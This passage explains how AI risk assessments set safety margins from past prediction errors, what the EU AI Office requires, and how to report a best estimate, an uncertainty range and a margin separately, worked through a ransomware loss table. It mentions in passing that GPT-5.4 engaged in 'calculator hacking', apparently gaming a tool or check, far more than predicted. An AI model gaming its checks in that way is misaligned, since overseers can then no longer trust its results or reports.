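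A margin based on past errors can be large. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, so a margin based on that record would multiply every new prediction by 21. OpenAI could argue for a smaller margin because it says it has fixed the suspected cause, but it would need new predictions and outcomes to support that. Past accuracy is also weak evidence of how accurate predictions will be for a model that can do things its predecessors could not.

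Developers must report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office before release, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The law behind the voluntary Code is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, by requesting information or recalling models.

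### Reporting the estimate and the caution separately

A tool's report should list the best estimate, the uncertainty and the margin separately, and show which figure suits each use. For the ransomware example, the report might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | Expected loss of 9 million dollars in 2027 |
| Uncertainty | 90 per cent range of 3 to 25 million for that year's loss, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between factors |
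| Margin | 50 per cent on top of the range, in case AI improves after the assessment |
| Who chose the margin | The regulator, in January 2027 |
| Figure to compare with the legal limit | 37.5 million dollars |

The top of a 90 per cent range is a 95 per cent upper bound, so the last figure is 25 × 1.5. The margin should cover only uncertainty that the range leaves out. If the modellers had already widened the range to allow for better AI, adding the 50 per cent margin would count that uncertainty twice.

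A regulator should use the best estimates to rank protective measures and the cautious figure of 37.5 million to decide whether a system has crossed the legal limit. A validator should score the 9 million as a best estimate, count how often losses exceed bounds like the 25 million, and check the 50 per cent margin against how much AI systems have improved after past assessments. If the margin is too large or too small, the regulator can change it without altering the estimate or losing its record of accuracy.
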